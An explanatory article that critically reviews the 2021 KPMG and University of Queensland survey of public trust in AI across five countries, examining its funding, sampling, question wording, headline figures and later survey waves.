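# The 2021 KPMG and University of Queensland survey of trust in AI in five countries

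## Who ran the survey and how it was done

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence: A Five Country Study* is a public opinion survey that the University of Queensland and KPMG Australia, an accounting and consulting firm, published in March 2021. Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and Caitlin Curtis surveyed 6,054 people in the United States, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wanted to know how willing people were to rely on AI systems, whom they trusted to build and regulate such systems, and what would make them more willing to use them. They found low trust and strong support for regulation. They collected all the answers in 2020, about two years before the release of ChatGPT, when people mostly encountered AI in social media feeds, email filters and voice assistants, often without knowing it.

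### The university, the firm and the money

Gillespie, an organisational psychologist by training, was a professor of management at the university's business school and held the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust. The University of Queensland set up the chair with KPMG Australia, made Gillespie its first holder, and announced it together with a new research project on trust in the digital age, including AI. KPMG funded a three-year chair, a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral researchers, according to *Cogin gets the engagement wheels turning at UoQ* in Campus Morning Mail, an Australian higher-education publication. The two institutions formalised the partnership in 2019, and the University of Queensland's *Trust issues* (2021) presents the five-country survey as one of its results.

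KPMG paid for the lead author's chair, and the grant for that chair probably also covered much of the cost of the five-country study. The University of Queensland's news release, *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes a study that the three researchers led "in partnership with KPMG", but doesn't break down the costs. University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the 17-country study that came next in the series, lists an Australian Government research grant and the KPMG chair grant as its funding. The chair grant's number begins with 2018, so the grant was probably in place well before the 2020 fieldwork.

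KPMG supplied people as well as money. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the report on the earlier Australian survey, Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis (2020) list five KPMG advisers alongside the three university researchers and thank several of the firm's partners for feedback. James Mabbott, one of those advisers, described the aim as combining KPMG's business expertise with the university's research on trust. The university team led the design, analysis and reporting of the 2023 survey, which is compatible with KPMG's description of the research as a programme that Gillespie runs together with the firm. A sponsor can do little to change how 6,054 respondents answer a question, but it can influence which questions the researchers ask and what advice they draw from the answers, and KPMG has a commercial interest in that advice.

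The five-country survey was the second of four. After the 2023 survey, Gillespie moved to the University of Melbourne. The university's *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie* says she leads research there on organisational trust, with a focus on trust in AI and with KPMG Australia as industry partner. There she led the largest survey so far. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) describes it as independent work by the university team, funded by KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university.

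| Published | Countries | People | Fieldwork | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Australia | 2,575 | 24 June to 21 July 2020 | Queensland |
| March 2021 | 5 | 6,054 | Mid-November to mid-December 2020; Australia, June and July 2020 | Queensland |
| 2023 | 17 | Over 17,000 | Late 2022 | Queensland |
| 2025 | 47 | 48,340 | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | Melbourne |

The five-country study reused the answers of 1,200 people from the Australian survey. The 2023 and 2025 samples are independent, so comparing them can show how a country's answers changed, but not whether any particular person changed their mind.

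### Samples and questions

The researchers found respondents through research panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. They surveyed 1,223 people in the United States, 1,229 in Canada, 1,202 in Germany, and 1,200 each in the United Kingdom and Australia. These figures come from Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey (2022), *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks*, a journal article that draws on the same data. The researchers matched each country's sample to census data on age, gender and location.

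The researchers took or adapted most of their questions from earlier journal articles and opinion surveys. Professional translators put the questionnaire into German, and into French for Canada, then translated it back into English so the researchers could compare it with the original. Back-translation can reveal words whose meaning has changed, but not differences in how people use the answer scale, such as a greater tendency in one country to choose its ends.

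Respondents also saw a definition of AI. The Australian survey defined it as computer systems that do tasks, or make predictions, recommendations or decisions, that usually require human intelligence. These systems pursue goals set by people without explicit instructions at each step. This definition covers route planners, fraud filters and self-driving cars, so two people giving their view of "AI" could have had quite different systems in mind. Partly for that reason, it helps that the survey covered AI that helps to diagnose disease and AI that helps to decide on hiring and promotion, as well as AI in general.

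### What a matched panel can show

Gillespie and her co-authors call their samples nationally representative. For a panel sample, this means that the shares of men and women, age groups and regions roughly match the census. Unlike a random sample, a panel sample does not give everyone in the country a known chance of selection. The usual margin of error for a random sample of 1,200 people is just under three points either way on a figure near 50%. A panel sample has no such guaranteed margin, because nobody knows how the people who sign up differ from those who never would.

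Matching respondents by age lets a woman of 75 who answers online surveys stand for women of 75 in general, though she is probably more at ease with computers than many of them. In a survey about AI, leaving this difference uncorrected may raise reported awareness, and perhaps trust as well. The Social Research Centre, an Australian research organisation, addresses the problem by recruiting its own panel at random from telephone numbers and addresses, and by telephoning members who have no internet access.

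Lockey and colleagues checked their 2020 sample on one trait that was not used in the matching. In that sample, 43% had downloaded COVIDSafe, the Australian government's contact-tracing app, compared with 44% in an Australian National University survey from May of that year. The agreement is reassuring because the trait is somewhat related to trust in technology, but the check covers only one trait in one of the five countries.

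Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a much broader test from the United States. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults in six online samples. Three came from panels recruited at random by post, and three from opt-in sources of volunteers. The opt-in samples all had quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education, and Pew weighted all six samples in the same way. It then compared the answers with 28 figures from government surveys and records. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the random panels. Among adults under 30, the average opt-in error rose to 11.2 points.

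Pew traced much of this to what it calls bogus respondents, who make little effort to answer truthfully and mostly say yes. About 8% of people in the opt-in samples answered yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the random panels. Matching cannot remove such people, since a careless respondent can have the right age and address. If 8% of a sample agree with everything and the rest split evenly, the survey will report 54% agreement instead of 50%. A habit of agreeing would raise both reported trust in AI and reported support for controls on it.

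These errors do not apply directly to the five-country study, because Pew tested only American suppliers and measured facts that have a true figure to check against. Specialists also disagree about how much the recruitment method matters. Dutwin, who runs a randomly recruited panel, grants in *It's Time to Be Honest About the Limitations of Nonprobability Survey Panels* (2025) that opt-in panels often come close to national benchmarks, but says they have problems with subgroups, even after weighting. Enns and Marshall, whose employer sells both kinds of sample, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (2026) that random recruitment is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. The Social Research Centre (2023) asks panel providers to disclose how they recruit and sample, which would let readers judge each panel individually.

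Readers can rely on the large majorities in the 2021 study, but the national figures are too imprecise for the difference between 48% and 52% to mean much. Results for young people should be treated with more caution than results for the full sample. Comparisons between countries may be somewhat more reliable than the figures themselves, but that assumes the panels err in the same direction in every country.

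### When a difference between countries counts

With more than 6,000 respondents, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Gillespie and her co-authors therefore reported a difference between countries only if its p-value was below .01 and its effect size, a measure of how large the difference is, was at least .01 on a statistic called omega-squared. A p-value below .01 means that if the countries did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a hundred.

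Omega-squared estimates how much of the variation in people's answers goes with the country they live in. In the notation of analysis of variance,

ω² = (SS_between − df_between × MS_within) / (SS_total + MS_within)

where SS_between is the variation between country averages, SS_total is all the variation among respondents, and the subtracted term, the number of countries minus one times the average variation within countries, allows for the differences that chance alone would produce. A value of .01 means that country accounts for 1% of the variation. People within any one country disagree so much with each other that even this low bar takes some clearing.

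Suppose half the respondents in four countries agree with a statement, and more do so in the fifth. With samples of this size, a lead of about six percentage points would satisfy the p-value condition, but the fifth country would need a lead of about 13 points to satisfy the effect size condition as well. On a scale question, the equivalent is a gap of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. A real gap of five or even ten points can therefore go unreported. The rule keeps trivial differences out of the results, but it can also leave out differences that a politician or a company would care about.

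### Why Australia is hard to compare

For Australia, the researchers drew 1,200 people from the 2,575 who had answered an earlier Australian survey in June and July 2020. This made the Australian sample the same size as those of the other four countries. People in those countries answered from mid-November to mid-December, about five months further into the pandemic, so where Australia's results differ from the others, it is unusually hard to tell why.

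The questionnaire had also changed in the meantime, so Australians got different wording on regulation, awareness of AI and AI at work. Lockey and colleagues report that 51% of Australians had heard about AI in the past year, while Curtis and colleagues report that 62% of people across the five countries had seen, read or heard anything about it. Someone who last read about AI two years earlier could be counted in the second figure but not the first. The change in the format of the regulation questions affects how those figures can be read.

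Australians were also more likely to agree with many other statements in the survey. In the full 2020 Australian sample, between 67% and 70% thought that fake online content, surveillance, privacy breaches and cyber-attacks were likely to affect large numbers of people, compared with 59% to 61% across the five countries. More than 70% of Australians said that assurance mechanisms, such as independent ethics reviews, would make them more willing to use AI, compared with 57% to 66% across the five. Because Australians make up a fifth of the combined sample, the gap between them and the other four countries is about a quarter larger than the gap between these figures.

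Australians may have held stronger opinions, or their answers may have differed because they were surveyed earlier and with a different questionnaire. Earlier questions can affect the answers to later ones, even when the wording is identical. The data cannot separate these explanations. The university's June 2021 news release still described Australians as "leading the pack" in distrust. It compared the 61% of Australians who expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates with 47% overall, without mentioning that the Australian answers were older.

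The 2023 follow-up allows a fairer comparison because all 17 countries were surveyed in late 2022. In that survey, Australian attitudes generally resembled those in other Western countries, such as the United Kingdom and Canada. Opinion could have converged in two years, but the result makes it more likely that differences in survey date and questionnaire caused at least part of the gap between Australia's 2020 results and those of the other countries.

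## How far people trusted AI and knew where it was used

Across the five countries, 28% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems in general, 35% were neutral and 37% were unwilling. These figures come from eight questions, some about how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output, such as a recommendation or a decision, and others about how willing they were to share information with the system. People answered on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing".

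The researchers reported the three unwilling answers as one group and the three willing answers as another, with only the midpoint, "neither willing nor unwilling", counted as neutral. This makes the results easier to read, but it groups people who are "somewhat unwilling" with people who would refuse outright. Lockey and colleagues also published averages for the 2020 Australian survey. On a 7-point scale where 4 is neutral, Australians averaged 3.7 for relying on AI output and 3.5 for sharing information. The average Australian leaned slightly towards unwilling, which is milder than "low trust" suggests.

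The researchers reported 35% of the five-country sample as neutral, although a person's average over eight questions would rarely be exactly 4, the neutral score. Either they averaged the percentages from the separate questions, or they counted anyone with an average near 4 as neutral. If they averaged the percentages, the 28% reported as willing to trust AI are not a fixed group of people, because the same person could be willing on one question and unwilling on another.

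The neutral answers are also hard to interpret. The study calls them ambivalence, which suggests mixed feelings, but respondents might choose the midpoint because they have no opinion, or because they would trust some AI systems and not others. The second view is sensible when the question is about AI in general, and the midpoint is the only answer on the scale that can express it.

### How 28% became 72%

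In its news release, the University of Queensland said that 72% of people "don't trust" AI. It reached that figure by adding the neutral and unwilling groups together, and nearly half of the 72% had given neutral answers. Adding the neutral group to the willing one instead would give 63% of people who don't distrust AI.

The claim that Australians were "leading the pack" is worse.

| Sample | Willing | Neutral | Unwilling |
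|---|---|---|---|
| All five countries | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| The 1,200 Australians among them | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| All 2,575 Australians surveyed in 2020 | 31% | 30% | 39% |

Of the five countries, Australia had the highest share of respondents unwilling to trust AI and also the highest share willing to trust it. If neutral answers count as distrust, Australia has the lowest level of distrust, at 68%. It has the highest level only if neutral answers don't count as distrust, and the comparison is then between 41% and 37%. The news release used one definition of distrust for its 72% figure and another for its ranking.

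The study found no significant difference between countries on this measure. The figures for the other four countries work out to about 27% willing, 37% neutral and 36% unwilling, so Australians differed mostly in choosing the midpoint less often. Differences of a few points mean little, as the last two rows of the table show, because drawing the smaller Australian sample from the larger one was enough to move the neutral share by three points.

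Startup Daily's *An overwhelming number of Australians don’t trust artificial intelligence* soon applied the 72% figure to Australians, reporting that nearly three-quarters of them were "suspicious of AI". In the survey, only 41% of Australians were unwilling to trust it.

Something similar happened with the 2025 survey. Gillespie and colleagues describe 54% of people across 47 countries as "wary" of trusting AI, and they describe the people counted in the equivalent figure for advanced economies as "unwilling or unsure". The University of Melbourne's media release for the survey, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge reflecting tension*, describes more than half of people simply as "unwilling to trust AI".

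### Trust, trustworthiness, support and acceptance

The survey also measured whether people believed AI systems were trustworthy, separately from whether they were willing to trust them. Across the five countries, 46% thought AI systems were capable of producing accurate and reliable results. Only 30% thought they were built and run with integrity, for example on sound ethical principles and with respect for users' rights. That share is close to the 28% who were willing to trust AI, which is consistent with the idea that doubts about the people behind AI reduce trust, although the two groups may not be the same respondents.

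One of the more consistent findings in the series is that people rate AI's ability above its integrity. In the full 2020 Australian sample, 56% thought AI in general was capable and 33% thought it operated with integrity and humanity. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the 2025 survey, describes a similar pattern in all 47 countries, with people trusting AI's technical ability more than its safety, security and effect on society.

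Support for AI was much higher than trust in it. In the Australian survey, 57% of people somewhat or strongly supported the development and use of AI, while 31% were willing to trust it. Lockey and colleagues write that 28% opposed AI and 26% were neutral, but those shares and the 57% add up to 111%. Their chart shows 17% opposed, and the 28% appears to be the figure for specific applications. Many people evidently want AI to be developed but would hesitate to rely on it or give it their data.

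Respondents also picked the word that best described their acceptance of AI. Across the five countries, 42% said they accept it, 28% tolerate it, 9% reject it, and about a fifth approve of it or embrace it. Only one of the five options is a refusal, and "accept", the middle option, can cover both mild approval and resignation. The headline that 72% of people don't trust AI is accurate but misleading, and a headline that 91% at least tolerate it would be about equally so.

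*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, found that researchers often use terms such as trust, acceptance and attitude interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, though only about a tenth of the papers focused on it. The review defines acceptance as willingness to use AI. That is close to what the five-country study calls trust, whereas its acceptance question measures general opinion. A "trust" figure from the five-country study may therefore be more comparable with another survey's "acceptance" figure than with that survey's trust figure.

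### Medical AI, hiring AI and age

People were more willing to trust AI that helps diagnose disease (37%) than AI that helps decide on hiring and promotion (23%). The figure for AI in general was 28%. The 14-point gap between the two uses is much larger than the gap of about five points between Australia and the other countries.

Australians' views of benefits and risks followed the same pattern in 2020. 42% thought the benefits of medical AI outweighed its risks, and the same share thought the risks of AI in human resources outweighed its benefits. Findings reviewed by Biały and colleagues may explain this. People tended to favour AI that they saw as adding to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical where it seemed to replace human judgement or threaten rights. Trust in medical AI may also come partly from trust in doctors and hospitals, while job applicants have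 less reason to assume that an employer's software serves their interests.

Few people were judging from experience, however. When Lockey and colleagues asked about AI in medical diagnosis, policing, human resources and personal investment, 81% of Australians said they were unaware of such systems. Most respondents may have first heard of each system from the researchers' description. The answers show how people reacted to the idea of medical or hiring AI in 2020, and they could change once people have dealt with a real system.

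Younger people were more willing to trust AI. In the Australian survey, 36% of people aged 18 to 39 were willing, compared with 24% of those aged 40 to 55 and 23% of those aged 56 and over. This gap is plausible, but its exact size may be unreliable because Pew found that errors in opt-in samples are largest among young adults. People with computer science experience were also more trusting than others, at 38% compared with 25%, while gender, income and region made no substantial difference. Most people in every group were neutral or unwilling.

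### Jobs

Australians were clearly more pessimistic about employment than people in the other four countries. In Australia, 61% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 47% across all five countries (University of Queensland, 2021). Without Australia, the overall figure falls to about 44%, which makes the gap around 17 points. That is too large to put down to chance, although the Australian survey's earlier date and different questionnaire may account for part of it.

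The wording also makes the Australian figure look more pessimistic than it is. The 2020 questionnaire asked whether people agreed that AI "will create more jobs than it will eliminate". In the full Australian sample, 18% agreed, 23% were neutral and 59% disagreed. Someone who expects AI to create about as many jobs as it eliminates should also disagree, so some of the 61% may not have expected a net loss. Still, few people in any of the five countries expected a net gain, and overall only about one in five did.

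### What people knew about AI

Although 62% of respondents had heard of AI, 60% felt they knew little about it. The researchers measured this perceived knowledge by asking people how much they knew about AI, how informed they felt about its uses, and how well they understood when it was being used. In the Australian version, answers of "not at all" and "slightly" counted as low knowledge.

Lockey and colleagues also report that 86% of Australians were interested in learning more about AI. This figure includes everyone except the 14% who were "not at all" interested. The researchers counted people with a slight interest as interested but people with slight knowledge as having low knowledge, which partly explains the contrast between the public's low knowledge of AI and its high interest in learning more.

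Of all respondents, 76% used social media, and 59%, including some who didn't use it, did not know that it uses AI. Therefore, at least 35% of respondents used social media without knowing that it uses AI, which is nearly half of all users.

### The ten-technology test

The researchers got the social media figure by asking people whether they had used each of ten common technologies and whether each one uses AI. The 2020 Australian version listed thirteen. Most Australians recognised AI in driverless cars, virtual assistants, smart speakers and social bots, which are automated accounts on social networks. Between 53% and 73% did not recognise it in product recommendations, social media, and apps for ride-sharing and holiday rentals. Lockey and colleagues explain the difference by whether the AI has a body or a voice, so that people notice it in a speaker that talks to them but not in software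 that selects which posts or products they see.

The researchers concluded from the low scores that people could identify AI no better than chance. This does not follow, because "yes" was the right answer for every technology on the list. A person who ticked "yes" every time without reading would get full marks. Someone who recognised AI in half of the technologies and answered "no" when unsure would score 50%, the score expected from tossing a coin.

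A little algebra shows how much the test leaves open. Suppose that a share k of respondents know that a technology uses AI and answer "yes", and that the others answer "yes" with probability g. Then

share answering "yes" = k + (1 − k) × g

For social media, 41% of respondents answered "yes". If everyone who didn't know answered "no", then 41% knew. If one in five of those who didn't know guessed "yes", only about 26% knew. If they had all guessed at random between "yes" and "no", at least about half of respondents would have answered "yes", so a share under 50% is evidence against random guessing. It suggests that people who were unsure tended to say "no". The share who knew could be anywhere from zero to 41%.

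People who answered "yes" for every technology in this test would appear to know a lot about where AI is used. Adding some technologies that do not use AI would have solved much of this problem, since the researchers could then have seen how often people wrongly said "yes". It would also have exposed the kind of careless respondents that Pew found in opt-in samples.

Whether people could answer "don't know" in the technology test also matters. The question about having heard of AI had that option, and 9% of Australians chose it. For the test, Lockey and colleagues published one "unaware" percentage per item, with no separate figure for "don't know". If the option existed, a 50% benchmark makes no sense, because people who didn't know had no need to guess. If it didn't, some of the "yes" answers were probably guesses, and awareness was lower than the reported figures.

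Germans felt better informed about AI than people in the other four countries, yet they recognised it less often in several applications. They may have overestimated their knowledge, or they may have had a narrower idea of what counts as AI and so said "no" to an email filter they understood well. The study's definition was broad enough that "yes" was correct for every application, so a respondent with a stricter definition would look ignorant even if they disagreed only about what the term covers.

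### How trust and awareness have changed since 2020

Trust in AI and awareness of it both rose in the five countries between 2020 and late 2022, according to the 17-country report by the University of Queensland and KPMG. The researchers finished collecting the later answers just before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot explain the rise.

Trust in AI fell after 2022. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's 47-country report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (Gillespie et al., 2025), compares late 2022 with late 2024 in 17 countries, including all five from the 2021 study. In most of these countries, people became less willing to rely on AI and saw it as less trustworthy, and more people worried about it. Over the same period, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%. AI use at work increased most in Australia, Canada, the United States and the United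 Kingdom.

Gillespie and her co-authors think that people who used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, saw its benefits but also its limits, such as hallucinations, in which a system presents false information as fact. That explanation is reasonable, but the meaning of "AI" also changed for many people in those two years. Respondents might have thought of a navigation app in 2022 and a chatbot in 2024. Trust in "AI" could then fall without anyone trusting either product less, and surveys of different people in each year cannot rule this out.

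The level of trust in 2024 nevertheless looks higher than in 2020. In advanced economies, which include all five countries, 39% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 28% in the 2021 study. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 2025 survey covered generative AI as well as AI in general, healthcare and human resources. Its average for advanced economies also covers 30 countries, including Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia, where trust is comparatively high. Some of the 11-point difference probably reflects the rise before 2022, but not all of it should be read as growing trust in the original five countries.

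Acceptance is even harder to compare. Gillespie and colleagues report that 72% of people, and 65% of those in advanced economies, accept the use of AI, but that most people's acceptance is low or moderate. They seem to have measured acceptance by degree, whereas people in the 2021 study chose among five words.

People's awareness of AI has changed less than their use of it. By late 2024, 58% of people in advanced economies regularly used AI on purpose. Yet across the 17 countries, the researchers found no discernible change since 2022 in how well people thought they understood AI or how often they recognised it in common applications. Across all 47 countries, 90% of people used platforms such as social media and half did not know that these involve AI, so at least four in ten were using AI without knowing it.

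## Confidence in institutions, and demand for regulation and independent checks

Someone who does not know that an app contains AI cannot check how the AI works, and has to rely on the company that built it or on a regulator. Gillespie and her co-authors asked how confident people were in different bodies, first to develop and use AI in the public's best interests, and then to regulate it.

Across the five countries, more people expressed confidence in universities to develop and use AI (77%) than in defence forces (71%), technology companies (64%), commercial organisations (62%) or governments (58%).

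### What counts as confidence

Those percentages include everyone who reported at least "moderate" confidence, the middle of five levels. If only "high" and "complete" confidence count, the figure for universities drops to 45% and no institution has a majority.

The 77% with confidence in universities includes people who chose the midpoint, "moderate confidence", while the trust questions treated their midpoint, "neither willing nor unwilling", as neutral. Counting "moderate confidence" as confidence is defensible because the phrase is more positive, but it makes the 77% a much more generous figure than the 28% who were willing to trust AI, so the two should not be compared directly.

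Independent research organisations and technology companies both scored 64%, but 13% of respondents answered "don't know" about the research organisations. Excluding those respondents raises the research organisations' score to about 74% (64 out of 87). The same adjustment would barely change the score for technology companies, at least in Australia, where only 2% had no opinion of them.

The 2020 Australian survey, for which Lockey and colleagues published the full breakdown, shows how confidence changes when the task is regulation.

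| Australia, 2020 | Develop and use: moderate or more | Develop and use: high or complete | Regulate: moderate or more | Regulate: high or complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 86% | 55% | 82% | 45% |
| Defence | 81% | 51% | 77% | 46% |
| Technology companies | 67% | 34% | 55% | 25% |
| Federal government | 65% | 28% | 68% | 32% |
| Commercial organisations | 61% | 24% | 52% | 19% |

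Lockey and colleagues conclude that Australians generally have less confidence in institutions to regulate AI than to develop it. The federal government is an exception, with slightly higher confidence in its ability to regulate. Confidence is 12 points lower for regulation than for development in the case of technology companies, and 9 points lower for commercial organisations. This suggests that people distinguished between the two tasks and were wary of letting companies regulate themselves.

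In the same survey, 76% of Australians agreed that commercial organisations innovate with AI for financial gain, and 35% agreed that they do so to benefit society. For government, the figures were 67% and 44%. A little over 40% of people under 40 had high or complete confidence in technology companies to develop AI, compared with just under 30% of older people.

Lockey and colleagues suggest that companies and governments could work with bodies that people trust more, such as universities, much as KPMG and the University of Queensland did on this survey. The researchers did not ask respondents whether their confidence in a university would extend to its joint projects with a company. Such projects could just as easily reduce confidence in the university.

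### An earlier American survey, and the university's name

The study adapted its confidence questions from *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Half of Americans had "a fair amount" or "a great deal" of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and 49% had that much in the US military. Universities and the military ranked highest in both surveys.

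Differences in the answer options probably explain much of the gap between Zhang and Dafoe's 50% and the later 77%. Zhang and Dafoe offered four levels of confidence with no midpoint, so respondents had to lean one way or the other. The stricter five-country figure of 45% is much closer to their result. The ranking of universities and the military is better evidence than either percentage because it appeared in different years and countries and on different scales.

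University researchers ran both surveys, though, and seeing a university's name on the questionnaire could have raised the ratings for universities. Some respondents may have rated universities more highly out of politeness, and people who dislike academics may have been less likely to take part. Testing this would require showing different sponsors' names to randomly chosen halves of a sample, which neither team did.

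If having a university's name on the survey raised trust in universities, the effect was probably modest. Defence forces, which did not run the survey, scored nearly as high. An Australian university's name should also help most in Australia, yet by late 2022 Australians were less confident in their universities than Britons were in theirs. In the country figures from Lockey and colleagues, the three most trusted bodies in each country were national universities, international research organisations and defence forces, with scores of 79% to 81% in Australia and 82% to 88% in the United Kingdom.

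### Confidence in government

Americans and Britons had little confidence in their governments to handle AI in the 2021 study, while Australians had high confidence in their defence forces and universities. The Australians answered a different questionnaire at an earlier date, so their answers may not be directly comparable.

Much of people's confidence in government on AI, or lack of it, reflects their trust in government generally. The researchers measured this general trust, and its correlations with confidence in government on AI were .57 and .62. A correlation of 0 means that two answers have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they have a perfect one and rise together. Squaring the two figures gives .32 and .38, so 32% to 38% of the variation in confidence on AI is shared with general trust in government. Some of that overlap may come from people who give high or low answers to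 everything.

A link found among individuals need not hold between countries, so it may not explain national differences. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that people with high trust in government tend to be more positive about AI, but countries with high trust are not necessarily more positive. An American who distrusts the federal government probably distrusts its AI policy as well, but this doesn't show whether such distrust accounts for the gap between the United States and, say, Germany.

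### How many people want regulation

The study reports that 81% of people think AI regulation is necessary. That figure seems to include everyone except those who said regulation is not required. If so, it counts people with no clear view as supporters.

Lockey and colleagues asked Australian respondents to complete the sentence "AI should be regulated by" by ticking every option they agreed with. Of the respondents, 66% ticked the government, 60% co-regulation by government and industry, 59% existing regulators and 42% industry. Another 4% ticked "Regulation is not needed", and Lockey and colleagues reported that the other 96% expect AI to be regulated.

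Respondents who opposed regulation had to contradict the opening of the survey statement, and anyone who did not state opposition was counted as a supporter. If the five-country average includes Australia's 96%, the other four countries average about 77%.

In late 2022, 70% of Australians said that AI regulation was necessary, compared with 96% two years earlier. The format of the question probably accounts for most of the drop, because support for particular regulators held up. In late 2022, 72% agreed that the government or existing regulators should regulate AI, and 72% favoured a dedicated AI regulator. This support may still have declined slightly, since people tend to endorse more items when they must answer each one than when they can leave boxes blank. Still, 70% is a much better estimate of Australian demand for regulation than 96%.

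Agreement about who should regulate AI does not show that people want it regulated. The clearest case is India, one of the 17 countries in the 2022 survey, where only 47% of respondents said regulation was necessary but between 81% and 85% supported each of the four kinds of regulator listed. Many of them must have taken the question about regulators to mean "if there is regulation, who should do it?"

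### Who should do the regulating

Countries differed more over who should regulate AI than the overall demand for regulation suggests. In the 2021 study, 71% of Britons wanted a new independent regulator, whereas only 49% of Americans wanted the government and existing regulators to regulate AI.

The 2022 answers were similar. In the United States, co-regulation with industry was the most popular choice at 60%, while 53% favoured the government or existing regulators. In the United Kingdom, between 69% and 76% supported each option that involved the government or a dedicated regulator, and 57% supported regulation by industry alone. In Germany, 64% supported a dedicated regulator, and between 52% and 55% supported each of the alternatives.

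In 2022, 45% of Britons had little or no confidence in their government to develop and govern AI, close to the 49% of Americans, but Britons still wanted their government involved. Low confidence in government alone therefore may not explain the American figures. People may want a government to regulate AI while doubting that it will do so well. Or perhaps Britons think of a regulator as separate from the politicians of the day, which would explain the popularity of an independent one.

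### Whether existing rules are enough

Belief that current laws and rules make AI safe to use ("perceived safeguards") was weak, and it was the strongest predictor of trust in the study's statistical model. Lockey and colleagues measured this belief in Australia with five statements. Respondents agreed most with the statement that there are enough safeguards to make them comfortable with AI (32% agreed, 43% disagreed) and least with the statement that current rules are sufficient to control AI (25% agreed, 47% disagreed).

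All five statements were favourable to the existing rules, so a habit of agreeing with survey statements would have raised the share who agreed with each one. The true share of satisfied people may be even lower. This makes the finding of low satisfaction more reliable than the finding of demand for regulation, which the same habit could have inflated.

It is less clear what people were judging. Only 5% to 8% answered "don't know" or skipped a statement, although 61% of the same sample reported a low understanding of AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, after all the interviews for the five-country study, and few respondents can have known how existing privacy or consumer law applied to AI. Most were probably expressing a general sense of being unprotected, so a good new law might not change these answers if nobody heard about it.

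The 2022 survey gives the cleanest comparison between countries because it used the same questionnaire everywhere. Lockey and colleagues found that 39% of Germans thought current safeguards were sufficient, compared with 35% of Australians, 30% of both Britons and Americans, and 28% of Canadians. They reported a lower figure for Finland, 25%, although they describe Canada's as the lowest of any Western country in the survey.

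### Independent checks

The 2021 study also covered five assurance mechanisms, including independent ethics reviews, ethics certificates, national transparency standards and codes of conduct. Depending on the mechanism, between 57% and 66% of people said it would make them more willing to use AI. Germans and Americans were less enthusiastic than Australians.

No more than nine points separated the most and least popular mechanisms, even though a code of conduct that a company writes for itself protects people much less than an outside review does. This suggests that people were reacting to the idea of a check more than to any particular one.

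"More willing" also has no fixed starting point. Someone who moves from "completely unwilling" to "unwilling" is more willing but still won't use the system. The question mentioned no drawbacks, such as a higher price or slower service, and its wording made yes the likely answer, because few people would say that an ethics review puts them off.

Even when people's intentions really change, their behaviour tends to change less. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do, on matters such as exercise and health. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36. None of the experiments concerned AI, but they give some reason not to treat 66% as a forecast of new users.

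Experiments with AI labels have given mixed results. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more. A certification label raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. This supports the answers in the five-country study, although both studies measured reported willingness rather than actual use.

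*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with a preregistered analysis plan. Seals generally did not affect participants' trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

How much an independent check reassures people may depend on their confidence in the institution that carries it out. A certificate from a university might reassure many people, while one from a commercial auditor such as KPMG would start from the lower confidence that people have in commercial organisations. The five-country questions described some mechanisms as independent but did not vary who would carry them out, so they cannot show how much of the 57% to 66% depends on the issuer.

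Assurance may also matter less for use than the question implies. After 2022, AI use at work rose sharply while trust in AI fell. People can end up using a system they do not much trust because of their employer, convenience or their colleagues' habits. An independent check would then protect them without being the reason they use it.

### Later answers in the five countries

Lockey and colleagues collected the next set of answers in September and October 2022, from about 1,000 people in each country.

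| 2022 | Regulation is necessary | Current safeguards are sufficient | No or low confidence in government | No or low confidence in commercial organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 70% | 35% | not given | 41% |
| Canada | 73% | 28% | 36% | 41% |
| Germany | 65% | 39% | 37% | not given |
| United Kingdom | 78% | 30% | 45% | 31% |
| United States | 67% | 30% | 49% | 39% |

In the 2022 survey, the five countries average about 71% on the need for regulation, ten points below the 2021 study's figure. Given the Australian example, this difference should not be read as a decline in demand. The 2022 survey also randomly assigned each person to one of five subjects: AI in healthcare, public security, human resources or consumer recommendations, or AI in general. Its figures are therefore averages of answers about uses that people view quite differently.

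Confidence in institutions looks stable where it can be checked. In 2020, 31% of Australians had little or no confidence in technology companies to develop AI, and 43% had little or none in them to regulate it. The 2022 figure for developing and governing AI together was 37%, the midpoint of the two. For commercial organisations, the 2020 figures were 37% and 45%, and the 2022 figure was again the midpoint, 41%. The exact match is partly luck, but there is no sign of a shift.

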